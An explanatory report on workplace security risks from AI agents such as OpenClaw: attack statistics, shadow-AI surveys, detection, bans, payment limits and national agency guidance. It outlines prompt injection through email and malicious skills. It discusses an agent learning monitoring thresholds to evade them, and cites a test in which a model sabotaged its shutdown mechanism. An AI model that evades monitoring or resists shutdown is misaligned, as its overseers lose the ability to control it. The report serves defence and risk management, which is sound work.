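Researchers found serious flaws in OpenClaw soon after it became popular. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes one that let an attacker obtain the key to a user's agent and run any program on the user's computer just by getting the user to click a link. Balilti reports that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of control panels open to the internet with no password, which exposed stored keys and entire conversation histories.

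*ASTELD* (2026) compiles figures from public trackers and security companies. Within five months of OpenClaw's rise, the trackers had recorded more than 100 security advisories, nine of them from 18 to 21 March. About 500,000 copies of the program were reachable from the internet. More than 30,000 had material security risks, and attackers could take over more than 15,000 directly by known methods.

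The number of advisories partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws. The count of reachable copies doesn't measure how many had access to an employer's data, and some presumably belonged to hobbyists. It also leaves out agents like the clerk's, which may be behind a company firewall and still read hostile email.

Skills may be the bigger problem for the clerk. Bitdefender's *Technical advisory OpenClaw exploitation enterprise networks* reports that an initial scan of ClawHub found almost 900 malicious skills, nearly 20% of the total. If she picked five skills at random, the chance that at least one was malicious would be about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). People don't pick at random, and a malicious skill that nobody downloads does no harm, but popular skills were not reliably safe. Cisco found that the top-ranked skill, which users had downloaded thousands of times, silently sent data to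 an attacker's server, according to TechRadar's *Shadow AI and agents like OpenClaw are hijacking corporate data too easily*.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 attacks (55.1%) succeeded against a variant called QClaw. The overall rate depends on how many attacks of each type the testers included, so the separate rates are a better guide to which attacks work best. Attempts to steal credentials succeeded 85.7% of the time, and attempts to get data out of the system 80% of the time. A thief whose email reached the clerk's agent would need to do both.

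### How many employees do this

Most published figures cover AI tools in general rather than agents specifically, and most come from companies that sell something related. The best known comes from a survey of UK employees that Microsoft commissioned from the research company Censuswide. Microsoft sells Copilot, an assistant that many employers offer as the approved alternative. Gartner (2025), which advises companies on technology, surveyed people in charge of cybersecurity. Computer Weekly's *How GenAI is breaking traditional cyber security awareness tactics* describes a Gartner survey of employees, and Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* describes a survey by the news site Cybernews.

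| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2,003 UK employees, October 2025 | Having used or tried unapproved AI tools for work | 71% |
| Cybernews | Over 1,000 US employees | Using AI tools that the company has not formally approved | 59% |
| Gartner, employees | Employees | Using personal AI accounts for work | Over 57% |
| Gartner, employees | Employees | Downloading or using unapproved AI tools on work devices | 36% |
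| Gartner, security leaders | 302 security leaders, March–May 2025 | Suspecting or having evidence that staff use prohibited public AI tools | 69% |

The password-manager company 1Password got a much lower figure, 27% of 5,200 workers.

Wording explains part of the spread. Workplace Insight's *Most people now use unapproved AI tools despite security and privacy risks* describes Microsoft's 71% as people who had "used or tried" such tools, which counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses it all day. It also reports that 51% used them weekly. If that means 51% of those who had ever used them, weekly users made up only 36% of all the employees. "Unapproved" is also broader than "prohibited", because an employee whose company has no AI policy can use an unapproved tool without breaking any rule.

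Gartner's 69% is a share of organisations, not of employees, and it includes organisations that only suspect their staff use unapproved tools. If each employee independently has a 1 in 850 chance of using such a tool, a company of 1,000 has a 69% chance of having at least one user. The two headline figures, 71% of employees and 69% of organisations, could therefore describe very different amounts of use, so their similarity doesn't mean they confirm each other.

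Evidence about agents is much thinner. Balilti, of Token Security, which sells tools for finding agents, reports that 22% of the company's customers had employees who actively used Clawdbot. The figure comes from less than a week of analysis, but it has the advantage of relying on observation instead of people's answers. It is again a share of organisations, so if the typical customer had 500 employees, one user per 2,000 employees would be enough to produce it. Companies that buy such tools may also differ from those that don't.

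In interviews by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, by contrast, no leaders at 27 organisations reported a shadow agent, though leaders at 26 reported unapproved use of chatbots. One put that use at "close to 80 or 90% of people". The interviews suggest that shadow agents were not an obvious problem in these tightly regulated organisations, but they don't rule them out. The interviews ran from December 2025 to April 2026, so some took place before OpenClaw had spread. Leaders could also report only what they had noticed. In one organisation, staff had built their own systems for searching company documents with a model, and management found out only when the builders wanted to share them.

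*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) comes closer to measuring the risky combination. This academic survey screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 and questioned 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. Of the 601 who used one at work, 23.6% had given it access to other programs, most often office software, calendars or email. About 39% had given it material they had not written themselves, and 12% had done both. A chatbot that reads strangers' documents and can also access a user's email is open to the same attack as the clerk's agent.

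These percentages apply only to regular users. The 23.6% becomes about 6% of UK adults when scaled to the whole screening sample, and the 12% becomes about 3%. Grosse and Ebert didn't ask whether the employer had approved each connection, so the figures include legitimate use. The only significant predictor of giving a chatbot access to programs was whether the employer allowed chatbots. The survey is two years old, and programs that connect a model to someone's email have since become far easier to get.

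A company cannot use this evidence to estimate how many shadow agents it has, but the surveys give it good reason to suspect that it has some unapproved AI tools.

### What shadow AI costs

Security vendors often quote IBM's 2025 study of 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches. One in five reported a breach that involved shadow AI, and breaches at organisations with a lot of shadow AI cost $670,000 more on average than at those with little or none. TechRadar repeats the $670,000 figure but credits it to Netwrix, a security company.

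Every organisation in the study had already had a breach, so the one-in-five figure does not mean that a fifth of all companies lose data through shadow AI each year. The $670,000 is a difference between two groups of organisations, and the groups may differ in many other ways. A company with a lot of unapproved AI probably also has more unapproved software of other kinds, a less accurate asset register and slower reviews, any of which could make a breach more expensive.

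Suppose a breach costs $5 million at a company with a poor asset register and $4 million at one with a good register, and that shadow AI has no effect on cost at all. If 80% of the companies with a lot of shadow AI have poor registers, their average cost is

0.8 × $5 million + 0.2 × $4 million = $4.80 million

If only 13% of the other companies have poor registers, their average is

0.13 × $5 million + 0.87 × $4 million = $4.13 million

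In this example, which uses invented numbers, the difference in costs is $670,000, and removing every unapproved tool would save none of it. In practice, shadow AI may well raise costs, for example because investigators can't trace where data went. To measure this effect, researchers would have to compare otherwise similar companies, or follow the same companies as their use of shadow AI changes.

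The incidents reported in the Australian interviews were mostly mild. Staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and draft submissions to regulators, and one organisation had a privacy breach when someone shared code that contained personal information. No leader reported a major incident, and several said they had therefore seen no need for drastic measures. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues consider this dangerous because an organisation can get used to small breaches until a large one happens. They may be right, but the absence of major incidents is also what one would expect if the risk were low.

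None of these figures separates agents from chatbots. A chatbot can leak only what somebody gives it, so past chatbot losses are a poor basis for estimating what an agent with access to a whole shared drive might cost.

### How companies find them

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network records | Company devices that contact an AI supplier or upload files to one | Home networks, mobile connections and models that run on the laptop itself |
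| Access grants | Apps that hold keys to company email, chat or files | Agents that use a signed-in browser or a password the employee typed in |
| Device scans | Program names, folders, add-ons and open connections | Personal devices and programs with unfamiliar names |
| Staff disclosure | What an agent is for, wherever it runs | Staff who fear punishment or don't realise that their tool counts |

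Network records are the easiest place to start looking for unapproved agents because most companies already keep them. One Australian organisation's data loss prevention software, which flags sensitive material as it leaves the network, raised over 1,300 alerts in a month. But network traffic shows only that a laptop contacted a model supplier and doesn't explain why. If the company pays for the same supplier's chatbot, an unapproved agent may be hard to distinguish from approved use.

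Lists of access grants show what an agent can reach, so they are more useful for judging how much harm it could do. Microsoft suggests looking for apps that have recently gained high privileges and checking whether each has a business purpose. A company can also require an administrator's consent before staff connect any app with powerful permissions. This would have stopped the clerk at the sign-in page, before the agent had any access.

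A device scan looks for the program itself. Microsoft's sample search covers the names OpenClaw, Moltbot and Clawdbot, because searching only for the current name would miss older copies. A search by name still misses any agent the company did not think to include, such as a newly popular one. Other searches look for behaviour, such as an agent program opening a connection that other computers can use or downloading tools. None of these methods covers administrators, some of whom can install anything without asking.

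Several detection methods together find more agents than one does, but fewer than they would if their misses were independent. If device scans found 70% of agents and network records found 60%, independent misses would leave 12% (0.3 × 0.4) undetected. The real share would be higher because both methods miss agents on home computers.

A company can estimate how many agents it hasn't found by comparing the results of two detection methods. Suppose a scan finds 20 agents, staff disclose 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The scan found 10 of the 15 disclosed agents, or two-thirds. If it found the same fraction of all agents, there are 20 ÷ ⅔ = 30 in total. The company knows of 25, so about five remain hidden. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. The estimate is probably too low, because employees who conceal an agent from their manager seem likely to also keep it off their work laptop,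 where a scan could detect it.

Access grants can reveal an agent on a personal device if it holds a key to a company service. If the agent uses a typed-in password or a signed-in browser instead, the company may learn of it only from the employee. If the company punishes an employee who comes forward, colleagues will be slower to mention their own agents. The NCSC recommends a no-blame approach to shadow IT.

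### The dispute over bans

Banning agents stops employees who would deploy them only because no rule forbids it, and an agent that nobody runs can't leak anything. Samsung banned generative AI internally in 2023 after staff shared source code and meeting notes with ChatGPT, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner*. The only Australian organisation that reported no shadow AI credited its early blocking of unapproved tools.

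In a blog post of 7 September 2026, the NCSC advised against relying on bans. David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, wrote that "Organizations can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*). The NCSC wants organisations to find out why staff use these tools and to provide secure, approved alternatives "where appropriate" (CIR Magazine, *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’*). It does not ask staff to stop using AI. According to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, it aims to reduce the risk rather than assume that organisations can eliminate it.

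Opponents of bans often cite a finding that 46% of employees would keep using AI tools even if their employer prohibited them. TechRadar attributes the finding to Software AG, and Durbin (2025), in *Shadow AI*, gives the same figure for knowledge workers. The figure is based on what people said they would do, and they may act differently with a job at stake. If the figure is right, a ban would still roughly halve the number of users.

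The more serious objection is that a ban moves the remaining use to where the company can't see it. Suppose 100 employees use unapproved tools and the company's monitoring detects 70 of them. If 46 keep using the tools on their own phones and laptops after a ban, the total falls from 100 to 46, but the number the company can't see rises from 30 to 46. Several of the Australian leaders expected this, and one pointed out that an employee can always photograph the screen. Their expectations are informed, but Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues did not measure use before and after a ban.

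This objection applies more to chatbots than to agents. A chatbot needs only text, which staff can supply with a phone camera. To do the clerk's work, an agent needs continuing access to her email and files, and the company controls that access. If the company blocks unapproved apps from connecting and refuses logins from computers it doesn't manage, an agent on her home laptop can still read whatever she copies to it but can't search the shared drive or send messages in her name. The company can enforce a ban on unapproved agents fairly well without trying to block every AI website. The ban has to cover personal devices too. Kaspersky's *OpenClaw threats* warns that personal devices often store settings for the company's private network and saved logins for its email, which an agent could use.

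Official and commercial advice on OpenClaw ranges from banning it to experimenting carefully. China has banned it from government systems, according to TechRadar. Microsoft thinks most organisations may do best not to deploy it. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* describes it as safe only in a disposable, isolated environment without sensitive data. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, has published practices for trying it with guardrails, drawing on the experience of companies including Microsoft.

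An isolated trial is a good way for engineers to learn about OpenClaw, but it would not replace the clerk's agent because it can't read her real email or look up real invoices. An approved alternative has to be useful enough that staff give up what they already have. In Microsoft's survey, over 40% of those who used unapproved tools did so because they knew them from their private lives (Euronews, 2025). More than a quarter said their employer offered no approved option, according to TechRadar's *What employee adoption of Shadow AI is telling the enterprise*. An approved tool might win over the second group quickly. The first group is already in the habit of using other tools, and at several of the Australian organisations unapproved use continued after staff got Copilot.

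### Approved alternatives in high-security settings

Approved agents can also misread a request or follow instructions hidden in an email. An organisation that offers an approved agent may reduce the risk per user but increase the number of users. Whether the total risk falls depends on how many people would have evaded a ban.

Suppose an approved agent is ten times less likely than a shadow agent to leak data in a year. In an ordinary office, 46 of every 100 employees might defy a ban, and all 100 might use the approved agent. The expected number of leaks then falls from 46 units to 10. Now take a water company with 500 employees who work on its control systems, where strict checks mean that only five would run a shadow agent. If all 500 get the approved one, the expected number of leaks rises from five units to 50. Approval reduces leaks only if

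users of the approved agent ÷ people who would evade the ban < safety advantage per user

The ratio is about 2 in the office and 100 at the water company, and the safety advantage is 10 in both. Apart from the 46%, these figures are guesses, and they leave out the time the approved agent saves. But they show why advice that suits most offices could make a control room less safe. A ban is also easier to enforce in a control room, because the organisation can keep the systems off the internet and limit access to a few people.

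An approved agent creates other burdens for such operators. Someone has to reassess it whenever the model or its permissions change. The operator also comes to depend on one more supplier, and several of the Australian leaders already had trouble finding out what their suppliers do with data or when they change a model. Organisations with four- or five-year budget cycles may not have set aside money for licences. The no-blame approach is also harder to apply, because an operator that must report certain breaches to a regulator cannot promise staff that owning up will have no consequences.

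The NCSC's phrase "where appropriate" allows an organisation to forbid agents on its control systems and offer approved ones in its offices. The organisation would still have to decide which rule applies to its documents. One Australian leader described the sensitive systems as locked down, with a few well-trained people in charge of them. But staff at these organisations had uploaded material to public chatbots that included engineering drawings, and an attacker could learn a lot about a pumping station from its drawings without access to its controls.

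## Limiting harm without predicting behaviour

The invoice company can limit its potential losses by restricting what its agent can do, even though it cannot predict how often the agent will misbehave after approval.

### A limit on payments

Suppose the company takes away the agent's direct access to the bank and gives it a single payment tool, a short program that people can read. The agent's tool call names a supplier and an amount. The program then

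1. looks for the supplier on a list of known payees, and stops if it finds no match;
2. stops if the amount is over $500;
3. stops if it has already sent 20 payments that day;
4. sends the money to the account number on the list, whatever account number the invoice or the model gives.

The most the company can lose through these payments in a day is

20 × $500 = $10,000

No failure rate appears in this calculation. The answer is the same for a reliable model, an unreliable one and one that a thief has taken over, and it stays the same if the supplier replaces the model overnight. Over longer periods, the limit depends on how soon somebody notices a problem:

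greatest loss = $10,000 × days until somebody stops the payments

If an accountant checks each day's payments the next morning, the agent may already have spent its second day's allowance by then, so the company could lose $20,000. If nobody notices for 30 days, the company could lose $300,000.

The payee rule doesn't change these figures, but it affects how much the company gets back. A supplier who is paid twice will usually return the extra payment or deduct it from the next bill, whereas a thief won't do either.

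The limit also reduces the work the agent can do alone. The agent may pay only 20 of the about 80 invoices that arrive each working day, none over $500. It can prepare the others for an accountant to approve. If each approval takes two minutes, each extra payment the company allows the agent per day saves the accountant two minutes and adds $500 to the maximum possible daily loss.

Small mistakes in the program can let the agent exceed the limit. If the count resets at midnight, the agent can send 20 payments at 11:59 p.m. and 20 more at 12:01 a.m. If the count is 19 and two copies of the agent submit payments at the same moment, both may pass the check. Engineers can prevent these errors by counting payments over the previous 24 hours and handling one payment at a time. They can also read the program to confirm that the corrections work.

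### What the limit leaves out

The $10,000 covers only money that leaves through the payment tool, and only while the program and the payee list are sound.

| Event | Effect | Further safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody with administrator access alters the program | The limit disappears | Require two people to approve any change |
| Agent or thief alters an account number on the payee list | The agent's own payments stay under $10,000 a day, but an accountant may unknowingly send $60,000 to the thief | Keep the list where the agent cannot edit it |
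| Agent emails the supplier file to a stranger | The company loses confidential data but no payment | Restrict recipients and the number of records the agent can read |
| Agent creates a purchase order and pays against it | Each action is within the rules | Forbid any account to do both |
| Agent rejects valid invoices | Suppliers charge late fees or stop delivering | Have a person review rejections |
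| Ten agents each have their own limit | The greatest daily loss is $100,000 | Apply one limit to all of them together |

The harm from disclosure is harder to cap than the harm from payments because data has no fixed price. The company could let the agent read only 80 supplier records a day, so copying a file of 2,000 would take 25 days. That would slow a bulk theft, but a thief who wanted one particular record might still get it on the first day.

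Harmful combinations of permissions are hard to rule out because the number of combinations grows quickly as permissions are added. An agent with ten permissions has 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. A reviewer could go through the pairs in a day or two and would probably notice that the same agent shouldn't be able to both create orders and pay against them. Longer sequences, and combinations that involve a second agent, are easier to miss.

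The same kind of check can protect actions other than payments. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) describes an agent that has to answer an email from Bob. A planning model fixes the steps before the agent reads anything untrusted: open the email, write a reply, send it to Bob. Hidden text in the email can't add a step, but it can make the agent record an attacker's address as Bob's. To stop the reply from going to the attacker, a method called CaMeL records where each value came from. Ordinary code then compares the address with a list of approved contacts and blocks the reply if it finds no match.

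Hayum and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write correct and complete rules for such a system, and that most users won't. Code can't check a written summary for misleading sentences the way it checks an address. A list of approved contacts excludes strangers, but the agent can still pick the wrong contact from the list. Similarly, the invoice agent could pay one known supplier what the company owes another.

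These checks are worthwhile because defences inside the model keep failing against attackers who adapt. Hayum and colleagues cite a study in which such attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 defences whose developers had originally reported rates near zero. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that prompt injection may never be eliminated entirely.

Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, prefers controls outside the model, arguing that a layer of fixed rules "cannot be deceived because it does not reason". This holds for persuasion but not for false entries in the data the rules rely on. If a payment program has a $500 limit and a list of approved accounts, no wording in an invoice can make it send $501, but it will send money to a thief's account if somebody has put that account on the list.

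### Least privilege and reversible actions

The payment tool is an example of least privilege. To apply the principle fully, the company has to limit both which permissions the agent holds and when it holds them. ASD recommends that credentials expire when a job is complete and that permissions be checked again before every privileged action, so that the agent can't keep using one that has been withdrawn. A thief can do far less with a stolen credential if it lasts ten minutes and covers one purchase order than if it lasts a year and covers them all.

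Mallah proposes that permissions expire unless somebody renews them, which would end access that an administrator granted for one correction and then forgot. But renewal can lead to approval fatigue, since an owner who renews ten permissions every month for each of 30 agents makes 300 decisions a month. Renewing harmless permissions less often would leave the owner more attention for the dangerous ones.

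If the agent needs a dangerous permission, the company can try to make the action reversible. Hayum and colleagues contrast draft emails and pending code changes, which a person can discard, with money transfers and deletions. Mallah considers tools for undoing agents' actions underdeveloped, partly because the outside systems that agents use don't provide a way to undo actions such as sending an email or settling a payment. He therefore recommends delaying outward-facing actions and requiring a person's approval for irreversible ones.

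Whether an action is reversible can depend on when somebody notices it. The company can keep the old version of every supplier record and restore it in seconds. But if the agent changes an account number on Monday and an accountant sends $60,000 to that account on Tuesday, restoring the record on Wednesday does not bring the money back. The company should classify a change of bank details as reversible only until the next payment to that supplier.

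### The six agencies' guidance

National cyber agencies recommend a similar approach. On 1 May 2026, ASD and its five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They sort the risks of agents into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

| Category | Danger | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its identity | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent, then alters contracts and approves payments with the agent's access |
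| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the agent up insecurely | A compromised scheduling component reaches customers' accounts because the agent relies on permission checks from start-up |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives people or follows hostile instructions | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
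| Structural | Failures spread between connected agents and tools | Agents hand vague tasks back and forth until the system strains, then accept one another's invented results |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an outcome | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and each one's log shows only part of the decision |

The categories overlap. In the procurement scenario, other agents trust the compromised one, which is a structural problem, and the audit log looks legitimate, which is an accountability problem. An organisation that scored each category separately and added up the scores would count some risks twice.

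ASD and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest checking whether a task needs an agent, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it. Organisations that go ahead should start with a narrow task, extend the agent's access and autonomy in stages, and reduce both after failures. Until testing methods and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

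The agencies don't define "low-risk" precisely. Payments appear in two of their scenarios, but an agent that can send only $500 at a time to known suppliers might reasonably count as low-risk, while the same model with access to the whole bank account would not. On this reading, an organisation can make some tasks low-risk by limiting what the agent can do, but not tasks whose usefulness depends on wide access, such as searching every contract for a clause.

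Under the guidance, organisations should also classify an agent's actions by impact, reversibility and likelihood. They can often judge impact and reversibility from the agent's tools and permissions, but estimating likelihood involves all the difficulties of testing. An organisation that can't estimate likelihood could treat a severe, irreversible action as likely enough to need a safeguard.

The guidance supports its advice with reasoning and scenarios, and contains no incident statistics or test results. The scenarios show how failures could happen but not how often they do. The guidance lists more than 100 practices without estimating how much harm each prevents, so a company that can adopt only ten has to choose by its own judgement. The six agencies' agreement is some evidence for the advice because they deal with real attacks, but they wrote the text together, so it does not amount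 to six independent assessments.

### Extending old frameworks to a new kind of system

The agencies want organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks, but warn that governance designed for people does not always suit agents. Respondents to the request for information that NIST published on 8 January 2026 took a similar view. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), NIST's overview of the responses (AI 800-5), reports wide agreement that the fundamentals of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. Respondents also widely agreed that agents pose novel threats and that security concerns hold back adoption.

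Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the most common single position in the submissions is to extend existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations want NIST to add material on agents to its current publications instead of starting a separate regime. According to the summary, respondents also see agents as categorically different from both chatbots and ordinary software, because agents combine non-deterministic reasoning with delegated authority, lasting memory and actions at machine speed.

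These positions are compatible when one is about the procedure and the other is about the system. Listing assets, limiting access and keeping logs make sense for a new kind of system too. Mallah, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, argues that threats to agents differ in kind but still recommends extending NIST's frameworks.

Some existing security procedures depend on assumptions that are false for agents. The usual procedure for a vulnerability is to repair it and then confirm the repair, but Hayum and colleagues, at the Center for a New American Security, argue that neither step works reliably on a model. Fixing this procedure would mean replacing its instruction rather than adding a paragraph about agents. "Confirm that the flaw is gone" would have to become something like "measure the attack success rate again, and limit what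 a successful attack can do".

Some writers overstate how much AI systems differ from traditional software. Hayum and colleagues write that developers can test the decision boundaries of traditional software exhaustively, which is true of a small program but not of most commercial ones. Mallah writes that indirect prompt injection has no analogue in conventional security. But ASD describes a trusted agent that carries out a stranger's request as a "confused deputy", a familiar security problem in which a program with high privileges misuses them on behalf of someone with fewer. The comparison helps a company see why the agent shouldn't hold those privileges, though it doesn't provide a way to make the model ignore the stranger's request.

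Respondents disagree more sharply about which safeguards to rely on. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), which AI developers support, considers traditional security insufficient and wants fixed rules combined with defences that can reason, such as models that look for suspicious instructions. Mallah accepts such models only as a supplement, because an agent that can deceive a person might also deceive a supervising model. Which safeguard should come first depends on the action. Ordinary code can enforce a $500 limit better than any model. A person or a model has to judge whether an email gives away a supplier's confidential terms, since code can at most restrict who receives it.

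Views also differ on what should be compulsory. Many trade associations want voluntary guidance, while Mallah wants compulsory reporting of incidents above a certain scale because companies have reasons not to disclose them. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that voluntary guidance would stay voluntary in practice. They expect courts to use a NIST standard as a benchmark of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to require it. If the standard adopted one vendor's method of identifying agents, competitors would have to use that method too.

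Strict containment has drawbacks for security as well as convenience. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, points out that securely built agents could help with long-standing security weaknesses. A company that kept every agent away from its systems would lose that help.

Many respondents have products or policies to promote. Companies that sell identity services, for example, recommend that every agent have its own identity. They may be right, but the number of respondents who favour a safeguard does not measure how well it works.

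### How far an agent resembles an insider

Several respondents compare agents to insiders, the employees and contractors who already have access. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the telecoms company Ericsson calls agents "new insiders". Part of the comparison is useful. Insiders have authorised access, so a firewall doesn't stop them, and a careless insider can do serious damage without meaning to. Companies already respond by restricting access, dividing sensitive jobs between people and keeping records that the insider can't alter, and all of these measures work on agents.

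Mallah extends the comparison with what he calls the synthetic insider threat. An agent with the wrong goal could gather data and credentials through steps that are each permitted. It has no colleagues who might notice odd behaviour. The abilities that let it navigate a complex organisation could also let it work out what the organisation's monitoring detects and stay below the thresholds.

The last step shows what a capable agent could do, and the company can act on the argument without knowing whether the agent would do it. Mallah proposes treating a growing store of credentials, saved files and organisational knowledge as a warning sign, even if no single action has raised an alarm. If the invoice agent needed three keys in January and holds eleven in June, somebody should ask why, whatever the agent's goals are.

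Agents are easier to test and restrict than employees. A company can test a copy of an agent on the same suspicious invoice 1,000 times, and it can withdraw the agent's access without a disciplinary hearing.

Deterrence doesn't carry over to AI systems, and the prospect of removal may create new problems. Mallah cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Tests of one older model don't establish how current agents behave at work, but they are a good reason to keep an agent's shutdown controls out of its reach.

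Individual accountability doesn't work for AI agents either. A clerk who steals can go to prison and may have to repay the money. An agent has no money to repay, and Mallah wants the authorities to clarify that developers, deployers and users are liable. Inside the company, each agent therefore needs a named human owner. The owner should also have the power to change the agent's permissions, so that they aren't blamed for something they can't control.

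Employees mostly fail independently, and assuming that agents do too would be the most expensive mistake. Suppose a company has 50 clerks, each with a 1% chance a year of falling for a certain fraud. Compare them with 50 agents that run on one model, which has a 1% chance of a flaw that affects them all. Each clerk or agent can lose $10,000 before somebody steps in.

| | 50 independent clerks | 50 agents with one shared flaw |
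|---|---|---|
| Average number deceived in a year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one is deceived | 39% | 1% |
| Chance that five or more are | about 1 in 7,000 | 1% |
| Loss if all are deceived | $500,000, but practically impossible | $500,000, once in 100 years |

The average loss is $5,000 a year in both cases, so an annual loss table would show no difference. But the agents' losses all occur together, and 99 years in 100 pass without an incident, so a clean record is much less reassuring for the agents than for the clerks. Real agents fall between the two columns because their inputs and permissions differ.

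The company can set one combined limit for all 50 agents. Running some of them on another supplier's model would help less than it seems, because attacks that work on one model often work on others.

Correlated failure also weakens the practice of having agents check one another. ASD and its partners suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and having a person approve them as well when the stakes are high. If three checkers each miss 10% of harmful actions independently, all three will miss 0.1% (0.1³). If they run on the same model and miss the same actions, all three will miss 10%, the same as one checker. Two employees make fraud harder because a thief must deceive or recruit both, whereas two copies of one model may accept the same forged invoice for the same reason.

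### What banks' rules for models offer

Banks have managed the risk of unreliable models for longer than most companies, though their models have usually been formulas, such as one that estimates whether a borrower will default. US bank supervisors issued their main guidance on this risk, SR 11-7, in April 2011. On 17 April 2026, they replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other supervisors. The supervisors also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

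The supervisors expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, though they may act over unsafe practices. They define a model as a complex method that turns data into quantitative estimates, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving. The guidance therefore covers a formula that scores a bank's loans but not an agent that pays its bills. Banks must choose controls for generative and agentic systems under their general risk management. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out the problem themselves.

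Several of the principles would still suit the invoice agent. One is effective challenge, which means critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them corrected. For example, someone outside the team that built the payment program could try to exceed the $10,000 limit, and should be able to delay the launch if they succeed.

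The Federal Reserve also asks banks to assess risk in aggregate, including the risk that several models depend on the same assumptions, data or methods, which is the problem with the 50 agents. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely until then. A company could similarly lower an agent's payment limit if its supplier replaces the model before the review is finished.

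Other parts transfer less well. To validate a model, banks compare its outputs with what later happened. If a formula predicts 300 defaults among 10,000 loans, the bank eventually learns how many borrowers defaulted. The invoice company can check ordinary payment errors this way, but diverted payments are too rare. The supervisors accept that material risk can remain after rigorous validation, even for the models their guidance covers.

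### Who accepts the remaining risk

ASD and its partners advise organisations to define in their policies who owns the risk of each agent and who is legally accountable for it. For the invoice agent, the finance director should own the risk, because she controls the money at stake and can refuse to use the agent. The engineers who built it have an interest in its launch, and its supplier doesn't know how much the company can afford to lose.

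With the old program, she signed for an expected loss of $9,000 a year. For the agent, she could sign a statement that sets out

- the greatest direct loss: $10,000 a day, or $20,000 before the morning check stops the payments;
- the evidence for that limit: an independent reviewer has read the program, tried to get round it and confirmed that the agent can't edit the payee list;
- the measured error rate on a random sample of invoices, and the attack success rate with the number of attempts allowed;
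- the harms outside the limit, such as disclosed data and late payments, with a safeguard and an owner for each;
- the changes that would cancel her acceptance, such as a new permission or a second agent.

The director can be fairly sure of the most the company could lose in a day, because the limit is enforced by a program that people have read. She is quite unsure how often losses will occur, because the error rates come from tests that may not match next year's invoices. If she stops the agent after the first serious loss, she only needs to decide whether the company could bear that loss, not how often it would happen.

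This reasoning works only for losses that the morning check catches. A dishonest supplier already on the payee list could send a false invoice for $400 every week. Each payment would pass the program's tests and look ordinary to the accountant, and the supplier would collect $20,800 in a year. The company has to look for such losses separately, for example by checking a random sample of invoices against the goods it received.

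The director also can't accept a risk on behalf of somebody else. If the agent reveals a supplier's bank details, the supplier may suffer a loss without having agreed to the risk. When outsiders could be harmed, the company has a stronger reason to remove the agent's ability to cause that harm than to estimate how rarely it would happen.

The company also cannot assume that insurance will cover the risk. American Banker reports that standard policies leave significant gaps, and that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That growth was probably from a small base. A company that counts on insurance should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers a payment that an authorised agent made by mistake.

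Finally, in accepting the risk, the director assumes she could withdraw the agent if the risk became too great. Mallah warns that staff lose the skills to do a job by hand once agents do it for them, so an organisation may keep the authority to switch an agent off but be unable to manage without it. The company can test whether it could manage by having its accountants process a full day's 80 invoices without the agent. If they can't, the director has accepted a dependence on the agent as well as the risk of its errors.
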